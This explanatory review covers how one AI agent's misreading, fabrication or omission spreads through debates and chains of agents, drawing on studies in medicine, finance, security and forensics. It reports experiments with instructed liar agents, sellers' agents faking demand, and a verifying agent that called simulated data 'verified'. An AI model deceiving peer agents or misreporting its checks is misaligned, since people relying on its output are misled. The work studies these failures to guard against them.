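# How one AI agent's misreading spreads to others in medicine, security monitoring and forensic analysis

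## What it means for one agent's misreading to spread

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one task and read each other's output. Developers have built such systems for medical diagnosis, security monitoring and the analysis of digital evidence, in part because several agents should catch mistakes that one would miss. But when one agent gets a detail wrong and the others treat its account as evidence, the error spreads from agent to agent and may end up in a diagnosis, a closed security alert or a forensic finding, even though every agent followed its instructions.

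*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small case of this kind. A team of agents had to decide whether a pathology photograph showed the petrous portion of the temporal bone, a dense part of the skull around the inner ear. In the first round, one agent chose the correct option, A, but misdescribed the photograph. It mistook a white specimen label for a surgical clamp, so it described a post-mortem specimen as an operation in progress. No agent corrected the description in the discussion that followed, and the team unanimously agreed on B.

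Zhu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the imagined clamp. This is plausible, but it rests on the transcript, and transcripts don't always show what changed an agent's answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) stopped agents just after they had read their peers' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. In 48.5% to 65.4% of the responses that ended in a changed answer, depending on the model, this early answer already matched the new one, so much of the written argument came after the decision.

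### Agents and how they work together

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model plus software that runs it in a loop, in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. The word also covers the simpler agents in the medical teams that Zhu and colleagues studied, each of which is a model with instructions and usually a role, such as radiologist, and acts mainly by writing.

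In a debate, each agent answers, reads the others' answers and revises its own before the group decides. The temporal-bone team worked roughly like this. Its agents all acted as general medical experts. A supervisor agent read their discussion, announced the answer if they agreed and called another round if they didn't.

In a chain, each agent works on the output of the one before it. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, give a worked example from finance. A researcher agent reports that Boeing's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, when the true figure was $63.1 billion. An analyst agent uses the false figure to compute an 8.3% rise. A writer agent attributes the rise to supply-chain disruptions, and a reviewer agent, which has no access to the company's filings, finds the text consistent and approves it. Because each agent sees only its predecessor's text, the chain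 has lost the figure's provenance, the record of which source a statement came from and who changed it on the way.

Many systems also contain a synthesis step, in which one agent merges the others' views into a single answer. In MedAgents, one of the frameworks in the medical study, a coordinating agent turns the specialists' opinions into a report, which the specialists then review. The arrangement affects how an error can be challenged. In a debate, other agents can challenge a wrong description with their own readings of the same source, but a simple chain provides no other reading. In a synthesis step, the agent merging the views may receive the right reading and still omit it from the answer.

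### Misreading, fabrication, omission and deception

A misreading is an agent's wrong account of something that is in the source material. In the clamp example, the white rectangle existed but the agent misidentified it. A fabrication is a statement with no basis in the source. Fabrications are usually called hallucinations, but writers use that word broadly. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) applies it to fluent content that is incorrect, unsupported, unverifiable or misleading, and Zhu and colleagues also classify the clamp error as a hallucination. The narrower distinction is useful because the two errors need different checks. A reviewer can check a misreading by looking at the one place in the source that the agent described, but must search the whole source to confirm that a statement is fabricated.

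An omission leaves out something that bears on the answer. In another of the pathology cases, the question was about a marked structure in a diagram of amyloid, an abnormal protein deposit. The agent stated a general fact about amyloid fibrils and never discussed the marked structure. Such an omission is hard to spot from the agent's text alone, because every sentence in it may be true.

Deception requires someone who wants others to believe a falsehood. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller who controls a group of bidding agents. The agents bid and comment on an item to fake strong demand, and a buyer takes their apparent agreement as a sign of value.

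The cases that follow mainly concern unintended errors. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave a false passage to some members of a debate. The paper calls a system benign when its agents follow the protocol and do not try to deceive one another. False content can still reach them through a document search, a web page, a fabrication by the underlying model or a misinterpretation. The false sentence looks the same to the agent that receives it, whatever its origin. Intent matters more to the defender, because a search for malicious agents will not find an honest one that has misread a label.

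### What the agents do in each field

In medicine, agents play the roles of specialists. They read a patient's history, laboratory values and images, propose a diagnosis and comment on each other's proposals. A clinician may then rely on the result when choosing a treatment.

In security monitoring, software raises alerts about suspicious network activity, usually far more than people can examine. Agents collect the related log entries and carry out alert triage, the first decision on whether to dismiss an alert or escalate it to a human analyst. The dangerous mistake is the false negative, a real attack that the agents judge harmless, because the alert may never be reviewed again once they dismiss it.

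Forensic agents search and summarise the contents of seized phones and computers and help interpret traces such as timestamps. An investigator or a court may depend on what they report. Becker and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which Trivedi gave language models an examiner's interpretation of the times at which a Windows computer had last opened certain files. The interpretation relied on the unsupported claim that Windows 10 stops updating those times by default. Most of the models confirmed it, although they had the knowledge to object.

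### The arithmetic of chains and majorities

If a chain has five steps, and each is right 98% of the time when its input is right, all five will be right about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). With twenty steps, that falls to 67%. This assumes that no later agent corrects an earlier mistake, which is too pessimistic for a chain with good checks but about right for one whose agents see only the previous agent's text.

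*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares this kind of decay to the children's game of telephone and reports a small test of it. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and, after each rewrite, answered factual questions about the original article. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% per step. GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards, so this rate is a poor guide to newer systems, but smaller losses compound in the same way.

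Parallel readers have the opposite effect if their errors are independent. If three readers are each right with probability *p*, all three are right with probability *p*³ and exactly two are right with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), so the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.9, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single reader.

This is a small instance of the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Minority Sentinel* (2026) identifies as the theoretical basis of majority voting. If voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each is right less than half the time, that probability falls toward zero. For example, three independent readers who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only 35% of the time.

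If in 5% of cases all three readers rely on the same wrong summary and err, and in the other 95% their errors remain independent, the group's error rate becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.028, or about 7.7%. Nearly two-thirds of its mistakes then come from the summary. The table assumes a choice between two answers.

| | Independent errors only | Wrong summary misleads every reader in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
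| Majority of three is wrong | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| Majority of five is wrong | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Unanimous verdict of three is wrong | 0.1% | 6.9% |
| Two-to-one verdict is wrong | 10% | 10% |

Adding readers cannot reduce the error rate below 5%, because the summary misleads them too. The shared summary raises the error rate of unanimous verdicts even more, from one in 730 with independent readers to about one in 15. A unanimous verdict is then only slightly more trustworthy than a split one.

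### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Agreement between readers is evidence only so far as their errors are independent. If two answers are initially equally likely, one reader with 90% accuracy moves the odds to 9 to 1 in favour of the answer given. A second, equally accurate reader who errs independently and agrees moves them to 81 to 1, and a third to 729 to 1. A reader who copies the first would agree whether the first was right or wrong, so the odds stay at 9 to 1. Most real groups fall somewhere between independence and copying.

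Measurements on language models put many groups close to the copying end. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as fact verification and code review. They estimated how strongly each pair's errors were correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For repeated samples of a single model, the median was 1.00, and a vote among three samples gained almost nothing over a single sample. Pairs of openly available models from different families averaged about 0.6.

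Li and Hai also derive the error rate that a committee approaches as it grows without limit, Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ), where *p* is each member's accuracy, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 90% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 4.9%, so even unlimited members would remove only about half of a single member's errors. The formula assumes equally accurate members with equal correlations, which no real committee has, so the figure is a rough guide.

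Using different models helps, but less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on a public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even across companies and designs, so better models may not solve the problem.

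*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. Weaker models probably account for part of that gap. But at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, and voting provided no way to identify it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

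Discussion can make agents' errors even less independent. Batra and colleagues had three copies of a model debate for twelve rounds and compared them with copies that reconsidered alone for just as long. From the correlation ρ between the agents' correctness, they calculated the effective number of independent voters as 3/(1 + 2ρ). This number is 3 when the agents' errors are unrelated and 1 when the agents are always right or wrong together. On questions where the agents had at first disagreed, the debating groups ended with 1.02 to 1.07 effective voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for the copies that reconsidered alone. In three-round debates, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than among agents that reflected alone. The models had only 8 to 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

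In that study, debate raised accuracy by about one percentage point over a simple initial vote for two of the three models. But the agents' agreement had become a poor measure of how many separate judgments it reflected. Reid and colleagues make the related point that agents sharing one underlying model tend to share its blind spots, so they are less able to correct an error that reaches them. Every agent in the temporal-bone team ran on the same model. Such a team lacks an independent check, meaning a review of the source material done without knowledge of the earlier conclusion.

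### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each case, and the temporal-bone photograph shows how they work.

- **Where did the error enter?** It entered in the first round, in one agent's description of the image. The agent's chosen answer was still correct, so a check of answers alone would have missed it.
- **What carried it?** The discussion did, as far as the transcript can show. The description became part of what the other agents read, and they built on it.
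- **Which contrary evidence was available?** The photograph itself, in which the supposed clamp was a specimen label.
- **Where could someone have caught it?** The best point was before the first description reached the other agents, by comparing each object it named with the photograph. The supervisor had a later chance, but its task was to find out whether the agents agreed.

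## A debate in which one of three agents reads a false passage

The transcript of the temporal-bone case cannot show whether the imagined clamp changed the other agents' answers. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately giving a false passage to none, one, two or all three of the agents in a debate. They then compared each group with three agents that had the same passages but never saw each other's answers.

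### The questions and the false passages

The questions came from three existing test sets. In WinoGrande, which tests common sense, a model chooses which of two options fills the blank in a sentence. In ETHICS, it judges whether most people would consider a described action ethical. In Complex Web Questions, it must combine several facts to find the answer, without options to choose from.

For each of 1,142 questions, the model Llama-3.3-70B wrote a believable false statement meant to point to a wrong answer. It then rewrote each statement in eight styles, including rumour, satire and propaganda. The resulting collection, called MINT, holds 10,278 passages. For example, the answer to one question, which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855, is Cambodia. According to the false statement, the country with code 856 has a long-standing cultural exchange with Vietnam, which often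 confuses travellers about the two codes. This steers the reader towards Laos, whose code is 856, without naming it.

A single agent that read such a statement lost 12 to 43 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model and the task. Becker and colleagues also tried a true passage on an unrelated topic, a false passage written for a different question, and empty filler text. These changed accuracy by at most 6 points, apart from one drop of 19. The style of the false statement made little difference, though clickbait and rumours did slightly less harm than the plain version. A filter for sensational language would therefore miss much of the harmful material.

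The debates used only statements that two other models had judged to support the wrong answer and, except on WinoGrande, to contradict the right one. This left 98 to 183 questions per task, and their passages were unusually harmful. On ETHICS, the selected statements lowered a single agent's score by 57 to 81 points, while the rejected ones lowered it by 14 to 27.

### Debate compared with a simple vote

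In each debate, all three agents ran on the same model, which was Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B. A misinformed agent's role description included the false statement as information the agent happened to have, with no warning that it might be wrong. The other agents saw only the question. The agents spoke in a fixed order, and each one either agreed with the current draft answer or explained its objection and proposed a replacement.

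Becker and colleagues tested two ways of reaching a decision. Under voting, each agent stated a final answer after the third turn and then voted anonymously. If the vote was tied, the debate continued for up to five turns in total. Under what the paper calls consensus, the group's answer was the last speaker's answer in the final turn, even if the others still disagreed.

The debate was compared with a majority vote among three separate answers from the same model. If one debater had read the false statement, one of the three separate answerers had read it too. Without this comparison, a debate with one misinformed agent could look robust only because the other two agents had never seen the statement. The results for GLM-4.7-Flash on ETHICS show the pattern most clearly.

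| Agents that read the false statement | Majority of three separate answers | Debate, decided by vote | Debate, decided by last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| One | 85.1% | 77.8% | 70.5% |
| Two | 38.6% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Three | 20.2% | 44.2% | 48.2% |

Simple arithmetic explains most of the second column. A single GLM answer was right 87.3% of the time without the statement and 23.0% of the time with it. If errors were independent, two uninformed answers and one misinformed answer would give a correct majority 81% of the time, close to the measured 85.1%. Both uninformed answers would be right in 76% of cases, and exactly one would be right along with the misinformed answer in another 5%. The uninformed answers outvote the misinformed one, which Becker and colleagues call dilution.

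Debate weakened this protection. With one misinformed agent, it was not significantly better than the separate answers for any model on any task, and on ETHICS it was 7 to 12 points worse under voting. Only the 12-point deficit, for GPT-OSS, remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the safer conclusion is that debate brought no benefit. Debate also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (word fragments) per question, compared with at most 4,800 for the three separate answers.

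When misinformed agents were the majority, discussion usually helped. Debate scored up to 24 points higher than the agents' separate answers under voting, and up to 29 points higher under consensus. The exception was Llama-3.3 on WinoGrande, where debate under voting scored about 7 points lower than the separate answers. Still, when every agent was misinformed, debate ended 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had never seen the false statement.

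Part of the recovery may come from the wording of the prompts. In the debates, the false statement appeared in the agent's role description, whereas the separate answerers received it as information for the task. An agent might give less weight to a detail about its character than to a fact attached to the question. The experiment did not test this.

### Who speaks last

The better decision rule depended on how many agents were misinformed. With one misinformed agent, voting beat consensus by 6 to 13 points for every model on ETHICS and for GPT-OSS on WinoGrande. Most of the difference came from debates in which the misinformed agent spoke last, so its answer became the group's. With three misinformed agents, consensus did about as well as voting or up to 9 points better.

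This advice is hard for a designer to follow, because designers rarely know how many agents hold a false belief. It also may not apply to larger groups. In five-agent debates on WinoGrande, consensus matched or beat voting in all but two of the configurations, including several with a misinformed minority. Any one agent is less likely to be in the last position in a group of five than in a group of three, which may explain part of the change. For GLM, much of the advantage of consensus came from final answers that the scoring software could not read, which counted as lost votes.

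Speaking order also affected the other agents' answers. Becker and colleagues looked at uninformed agents that disagreed with the misinformed agent in the first turn. These agents switched to its answer in the second turn in 24% to 62% of cases when the misinformed agent spoke last, but in only 0% to 17% when it spoke first.

The gap may be due to recency, since the last speaker's answer is the freshest when the next turn begins. The two figures may also differ because they describe agents at different stages. Agents that still disagree at the end of a turn have already seen and rejected the misinformed agent's answer if it spoke first, but have not yet seen it when they answer if it spoke last. Part of the gap is therefore probably the difference between a first and a second reaction. The risk for a designer is the same under either explanation, because a false claim made at the end of a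 turn reaches agents that have not yet had a chance to object.

### More disagreement, not more persuasion

Becker and colleagues measured how often an uninformed agent that disagreed with a peer adopted that peer's answer one turn later. On ETHICS, it adopted a misinformed peer's answer 20% to 25% of the time and another uninformed peer's answer 48% to 50% of the time, even though the misinformed peer had a specific, confident-sounding fact to cite. For changes between the second and third turns, the two rates did not reliably differ.

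The misinformed agent gained influence by disagreeing more often. It disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent. If it disagreed in 70 of 100 cases and persuaded the listener in 22% of those, it would change about 15 answers. An uninformed agent that disagreed in 10 cases and persuaded the listener in 49% of them would change about 5.

The comparison makes the listeners look slightly better than they are. An uninformed agent that dissents is usually right, so the test partly compares false objections with true ones. It does not show how a false claim would fare against an equally well-supported true one.

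Speaking order could easily have hidden this result. In another set of debates, the misinformed agent always spoke last. With Llama-3.3 on Complex Web Questions, uninformed agents in those debates adopted its answer 66% of the time, compared with 6% for a dissenting peer's answer. The advantage disappeared when the experimenters assigned speaking positions at random.

Discussion also led some misinformed agents to drop the wrong answer. On ETHICS, the share of them that held it fell from 53–64% in the first turn to 31–47% in the third, while the share among agents that had never read the false statement rose from about 16% to 26–31%.

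### Why false testimony was more persuasive in the TIDE experiment

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) seem to have reached the opposite result in *When Truth Is Distributed*. Their test, ForesightSafety-TIDE, consists of 120 stories in which characters move an object between containers. Five agents each know part of the story, and they can work out where the object ended up only by combining what they know. Two agents witness the final move. In the honest version both report it truthfully, and in the deceptive version one lies.

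In one story, a turnip goes from a blue box to a green bottle and then to a green pantry. The agents playing Hannah and Lucas both see the move to the pantry. In the deceptive version, Hannah adds an invented final move back to the bottle.

The lie reduced the share of groups with a majority for the true location from 72.5% to 14.2% and raised the share with a majority for the false one from 4.4% to 43.3%, excluding the liar's own vote. Yan and colleagues then examined the public statements of the three agents that had not seen the final move. These agents referred to both witnesses about equally often, but 70.7% of their statements endorsed the liar's location, compared with 25.4% for the honest witness's.

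Several differences in design could explain the conflict. The most obvious one, intent, explains little of the damage, although an instructed liar repeats its story while an honest agent may drop a mistaken belief. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the liar gave its false testimony and left before the discussion began. Only 37 of 120 groups found the truth, compared with 93 when the same witness left without testifying. Speaking order cannot explain the result either, because all agents in TIDE published their statements at the same time.

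The listeners' prior knowledge probably matters more. An uninformed agent in the MINT debates could usually answer the commonsense and moral questions without help, so it could compare a false claim with its own answer. In TIDE, more than three-quarters of the initial votes were "unknown", and the agents had to rely on testimony that they had no decisive way to check. Lucas can truthfully report that the turnip went into the pantry, but he cannot rule out a later move. TIDE deliberately gives each deceptive story two coherent endings, one in which the liar is unreliable and one in which the honest witness is. Abstention, meaning a justified refusal to conclude, was often the best response for an agent that saw neither the final move nor what followed. The low rate of true majorities therefore overstates the agents' failure, although the 43.3% that settled on the false location were wrong.

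In many stories, one or two honest agents also accidentally supported the lie. They had last seen the object at the false location, before its final move, and said so. Their reports were true but out of date, and could easily pass for corroboration.

The two papers also measure adoption differently. Becker and colleagues counted only agents that had first disagreed, which separates persuasion from the number of chances to persuade. Yan and colleagues counted all statements by the three agents, including agents that had never held another view. Each statement could endorse only one location, so any statement that endorsed the liar's location could not endorse the honest witness's.

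Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, provide some support for the explanation based on prior knowledge. They had models answer questions with or without the relevant evidence, and with or without a message from another model. In all 25 combinations of model and test set, the message affected answers more when the receiver lacked evidence. But even on questions that a receiver could answer correctly from its evidence alone, it switched to a wrong answer in 11% of cases after seeing the message, and in up to 32% for one combination. The team examined 82 of these changes and found that the receiver had copied the message's specific error in 77.

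The findings of the two debate experiments are therefore compatible. A false claim has no special persuasive power over agents that can judge the question themselves, but it has much more over agents that depend on a witness they cannot check. Neither study tested this explanation directly. The second situation is common in professional work. If only one agent has seen a scan or a log file, the others are in much the same position as the listeners in TIDE.

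### An early warning and a late verifier

Becker and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, they added a sentence to every agent's instructions to warn it that extra information "may be unreliable or incorrect" and tell it to check that information against its own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had read the false statement, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points under voting and 28 under consensus. It helped in eight of the nine combinations of model and task. For GPT-OSS on WinoGrande, accuracy under consensus rose from 44.8% to 72.7%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss.

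When only one agent was misinformed, the warning helped less under voting. It raised scores by 6 to 10 points on WinoGrande and for GPT-OSS on ETHICS, with no clear benefit elsewhere. Under voting, the warning did not measurably lower scores when the passage was true or absent. Under consensus, however, it lowered GLM's WinoGrande score by 7 points when there was no passage.

Gong and colleagues had less success with general caution. They tried labelling another model's message as unverified tool output, and they tried an instruction to put the evidence first, but neither made a detectable difference to how often the message overrode a correct answer. Pointing to the exact location of the error helped more than a generic warning, but this requires someone to have already found the error. Pointing to the wrong location did not help.

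The two sets of results may differ because the warnings came at different points. In the MINT debates, the warning also reached the agents that had the false statement, so they could discount the statement before repeating it. The gains were largest when every agent had the statement, which fits this explanation. In the experiments by Gong and colleagues, the warning came after another model had already adopted the error as its conclusion.

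The other remedy was a verifier, an extra agent that read the debate after the others stated their solutions. It listed every claim that the question itself did not support and noted whether each seemed plausible. The debating agents saw this list before giving their final answers and voting. The verifier changed 2% to 25% of the final answers but never improved accuracy, and on ETHICS it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama-3.3 and 8 for GLM.

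Becker and colleagues attribute the failure to timing and conclude that a remedy has to be applied during the discussion. They may be right, but the test cannot show whether the timing or the content of the verifier's list was responsible. The verifier had no outside source, and commonsense and moral questions require background knowledge that they do not state, so a list of unsupported claims would include many true ones. The team also tested the verifier only with one misinformed agent, where there was less lost accuracy to recover.

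Yan and colleagues tried having reviewers speak earlier, by adding three observers with no first-hand knowledge who commented in every round. Majorities for the false location fell by 90% across the whole group, but majorities for the true one also fell. The observers made the group more cautious without helping it find the answer. That caution could still be useful to a security team if alerts the agents can't agree on go to a human analyst.

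### Other tasks and stronger models

The MINT debates covered general knowledge, common sense and everyday morality. A model can often check a claim about calling codes against what it learned in training, but its training won't have included a particular patient's potassium level or a particular server's log. The warning's instruction to consult one's own knowledge may therefore help less in professional work, where an agent would have to check the original record.

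Another limitation is that two of the three debating models, GLM and GPT-OSS, also served as the judges that selected the harmful passages. However, GLM was still the most susceptible and Llama-3.3 the least when none of the judges were being tested. Every misinformed agent in a debate received the same false statement, and no debate mixed models. The effect sizes are therefore a poor guide to how often a working system would fail.

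All three models in these debates were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Later experiments give little reason to expect that greater capability alone solves the problem, though they used other tasks and so do not show how stronger models would handle MINT. In TIDE, Yan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5, with reasoning set to low or switched off. Grok-4.5 recovered the truth most often when every agent was honest and least often when one lied, with its success rate falling by 79 percentage points. Gong and colleagues found that more accurate senders misled their receivers less often because they made fewer mistakes. When a strong sender did make a mistake, its message could still replace a correct answer.

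## A wrong fact passed along a chain of agents

In the debates, every agent had the original question and could compare a peer's claim with its own answer. Later agents in a chain often have only what the previous agent wrote. If that text is a summary, it may leave out the details that would expose a mistake.

### From a raw figure to an approved conclusion

In August 2026, Singh and Pawar measured this loss in the chain of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer from the Boeing example. The chain answered 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of test questions with known answers, based on real filings. After the first stage, a program changed two or three numbers per question, 346 in total. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The remaining agents then worked as usual.

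Two detectors checked the text after each stage. GPT-4o acted as a forensic auditor without access to the filings, and a program compared the numbers with the known answers, the supporting passages and the researcher's unaltered text.

| Stage | The Boeing error at this stage | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Costs were $71.2 billion (true figure: $63.1 billion) | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
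| Analyst | Costs rose 8.3% | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | Supply-chain disruptions drove costs up | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | The analysis is sound | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The percentages cover all 346 errors, and the Boeing figure is only an illustration. At the first stage, a reader can refute the figure by looking at the filing. To check the 8.3% rise, a reader has to find the costs for two years and redo the calculation. The writer then adds an explanation, which a filing that mentions supply-chain trouble could seem to confirm. By the last stage, a reviewer has also approved the claim.

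GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21.1 percentage points along the chain, with more than half of the drop at the first handover. In the final report, both detectors missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%). Singh and Pawar state that every error was detectable at the first stage, but the combined detection rate they report for that stage is 97.7%. The detectors flagged the few remaining errors only at later stages.

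An error can also escape detection because a later agent left the figure out. In a further experiment with a different model and no checking, only 60.7% of the planted errors reached the final report. The 23.7% may therefore include some errors that had already disappeared. It may also include the worst kind, in which the $71.2 billion is gone but the 8.3% remains.

A stronger detector helps only up to a point. Singh and Pawar gave five models the first-stage text without the filings, and the models found between 51% and 87% of the errors. They caught most of the false percentages, which often looked absurd, but missed more of the false dollar amounts, which can look plausible, as $71.2 billion does for a company of Boeing's size.

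### Checks at each handover

A further experiment compared three versions of the chain: one without checks, one with a check after the last agent, and one with the same check at every handover. The check was a program that stored the correct figures. At a handover, it marked wrong numbers and added an instruction for the next agent to use the correct ones.

The final check left 58.4% of the errors in place, barely fewer than with no check. Checking at each handover reduced that to 16.2%. The number of reports free of planted errors rose from 28 to 96 out of 140.

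Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the tool used, but their comparison overstates the effect of timing. No agent came after the final check, so the errors it flagged could not be corrected. A fairer test would have sent the flagged report back to the writer. The checking tool also had the right answers, which a working system rarely has.

The checks lowered the reports' score for internal consistency from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5, because in 87 cases the next agent removed the incorrect number without inserting the correct one. False alarms were not the reason, since only 1 of 266 interventions rejected a correct value.

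### The transition probabilities

Singh and Pawar model the chain as a Markov process, in which an error's chance of passing the next handover depends only on its current form. They set each chance to the share of errors that the check at that handover missed: 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Out of 1,000 errors, 246 would pass the first check, 119 of those would pass the second, and 106 of those would pass the third. The predicted survival rate is therefore 10.6%, compared with the measured 16.2%.

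The paper attributes the gap to numbers that an agent had rounded or reformatted. But the multiplication also assumes that later checks catch errors the first check missed as often as they catch errors in general, which was not true here. The first check flagged 75.4% of the errors and all three together flagged 76.9%, so the second and third added only 1.5 points. The remaining 23.1% passed every check, more than twice the predicted share. Some of these errors presumably dropped out of the text anyway.

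The 89.3% is also easy to misread as the share of errors missed once they are part of a narrative, but it includes wrong values that were no longer in the text. By the third check, only 24.6% of the wrong values remained, and the check flagged 10.7% of the original total, which is more than two-fifths of what was left. The same calculation gives 78% for the first check and 74% for the second. Detection does get harder, but less steeply than a reader would infer from the transition probabilities.

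### What summaries leave out

A chain can lose essential information even if no agent states anything false. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave mathematical problems to chains of three or four stages. In one version, each later stage saw only the previous stage's output. In the other, it also saw the original problem. The largest gap was for Gemma 3 12B, which solved 15.0% of the problems in one test set when later stages didn't see the original problem and 55.5% when they did.

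Much of the loss depended on a single instruction. A stage told to list the quantities in the problem could record two numbers and omit how they were related, much as a list of a patient's potassium readings might omit their times. Telling the stage to keep "every relationship stated between them" cut Gemma's loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. The size of the effect probably won't carry over, since the models were small and the loss was lower on the one non-mathematical task that the team could measure cleanly.

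Detail can also be lost before it reaches the first agent. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that searches records of a computer's activity for the cause of a fault. The software around the agent cut off search results at a fixed length, which shortened about a third of 11,189 results. Among the cut results, a list near the beginning reached the agent in 99.3% of calls and a list near the end in only 4.7%.

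The damage depended on whether the agent had another way to find the answer. In a controlled test where it had one, the agent named the culprit in 15 of 15 runs with cut results and 14 of 15 with complete ones, but it needed 28% more tool calls when the results were cut. On a record from a real deployment, where the culprit was less conspicuous, it succeeded in 3 of 6 runs with complete results and none of 5 with cut ones. The samples are small, but they suggest a weakness in handover checks. A checker that sees only the cut result will approve a statement that the full record contradicts.

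Missing findings can mislead later agents in the same way. In a separate set of runs by Sehgal and colleagues, 98 of 554 worker agents passed on no findings, which looked the same to the next stage as a search that had found nothing.

Chains that keep all the earlier material may do better. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) gave every agent the original prompt and all previous answers. From the first agent to the third, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 to 0.272, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. However, the averages for each model match the averages for each position, so GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and Llama 3 70B always third. The improvement may be due as much to the change of model as to the fuller context.

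### Where errors entered in 95 failed runs

Planting errors lets researchers see how a mistake spreads, but not where mistakes normally begin. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for where the error began in 95 failed runs, 88 of them from the public collection Who&When. These came from two systems: Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse, read files and write code, and CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team of experts.

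A separate copy of Claude read the full log of each run and recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, the step where it occurred, and its category. The categories included fabrications and misread observations. The misread observations category also included omissions in which an agent received an observation but dropped it.

In the Who&When runs, the median error entered 18% of the way through. After an agent misread an observation, a median of 8.5 steps passed before the system issued the faulty output as final or the run ended, compared with 5 steps after a fabrication.

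With only 10 misread observations and 25 fabrications, the data are too thin to conclude that misreadings travel further because they contain some truth. For ten cases, the usual 95% confidence interval for a median runs from the second-lowest value to the second-highest, which is nearly the whole range. Run length is an even bigger problem. About 23 of the 25 fabrications came from CaptainAgent, whose runs had a median of 9 steps, compared with 33 for Magentic-One, and an error can't travel 18 steps in a nine-step run. The median distance for all CaptainAgent errors was also 5 steps, so the difference between the two kinds of error may simply be a difference between the two systems.

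The origins are also uncertain. No human repeated Claude's annotation, though people had already labelled the decisive mistake in each Who&When run. The origin Claude identified was within one step of that label in 52 of the 88 runs, more than one step earlier in most of the others, and later than the label in 11. An earlier origin may still be right, because an agent can write a false assumption into a plan long before anyone acts on it.

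The finding about unused evidence is better supported. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those. In one case, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. For Magentic-One, Wang and colleagues report unused contradicting evidence in 90% of 29 runs, although their table counts only whether such evidence was present. If the 29 runs were a random sample, the plausible range for the true rate would be about 74% to 96%.

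However, all of these runs had failed. If an agent notices a contradiction and corrects the error, the run may succeed and be left out of the collection. The 90% figure therefore applies only to failed runs and is not an estimate of how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general.

### Whether earlier checks are better

The results so far favour checking a fact before another agent builds on it, but they don't show that every remedy works best at the earliest point. Bu and colleagues tested chains in which only one handover lost much detail, and let a single stage see the original problem again. For all seven models on both test sets, this worked better at the stage after that handover than at the stage before it. With Gemma 3 12B, showing the problem to the later stage recovered 23.5 points, while showing it to the earlier stage lost another 2.5.

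The two findings concern different kinds of damage. A false number is easiest to remove before anyone uses it. A relationship lost in summarizing has to be restored after that step, because summarizing would remove it again if it were restored earlier.

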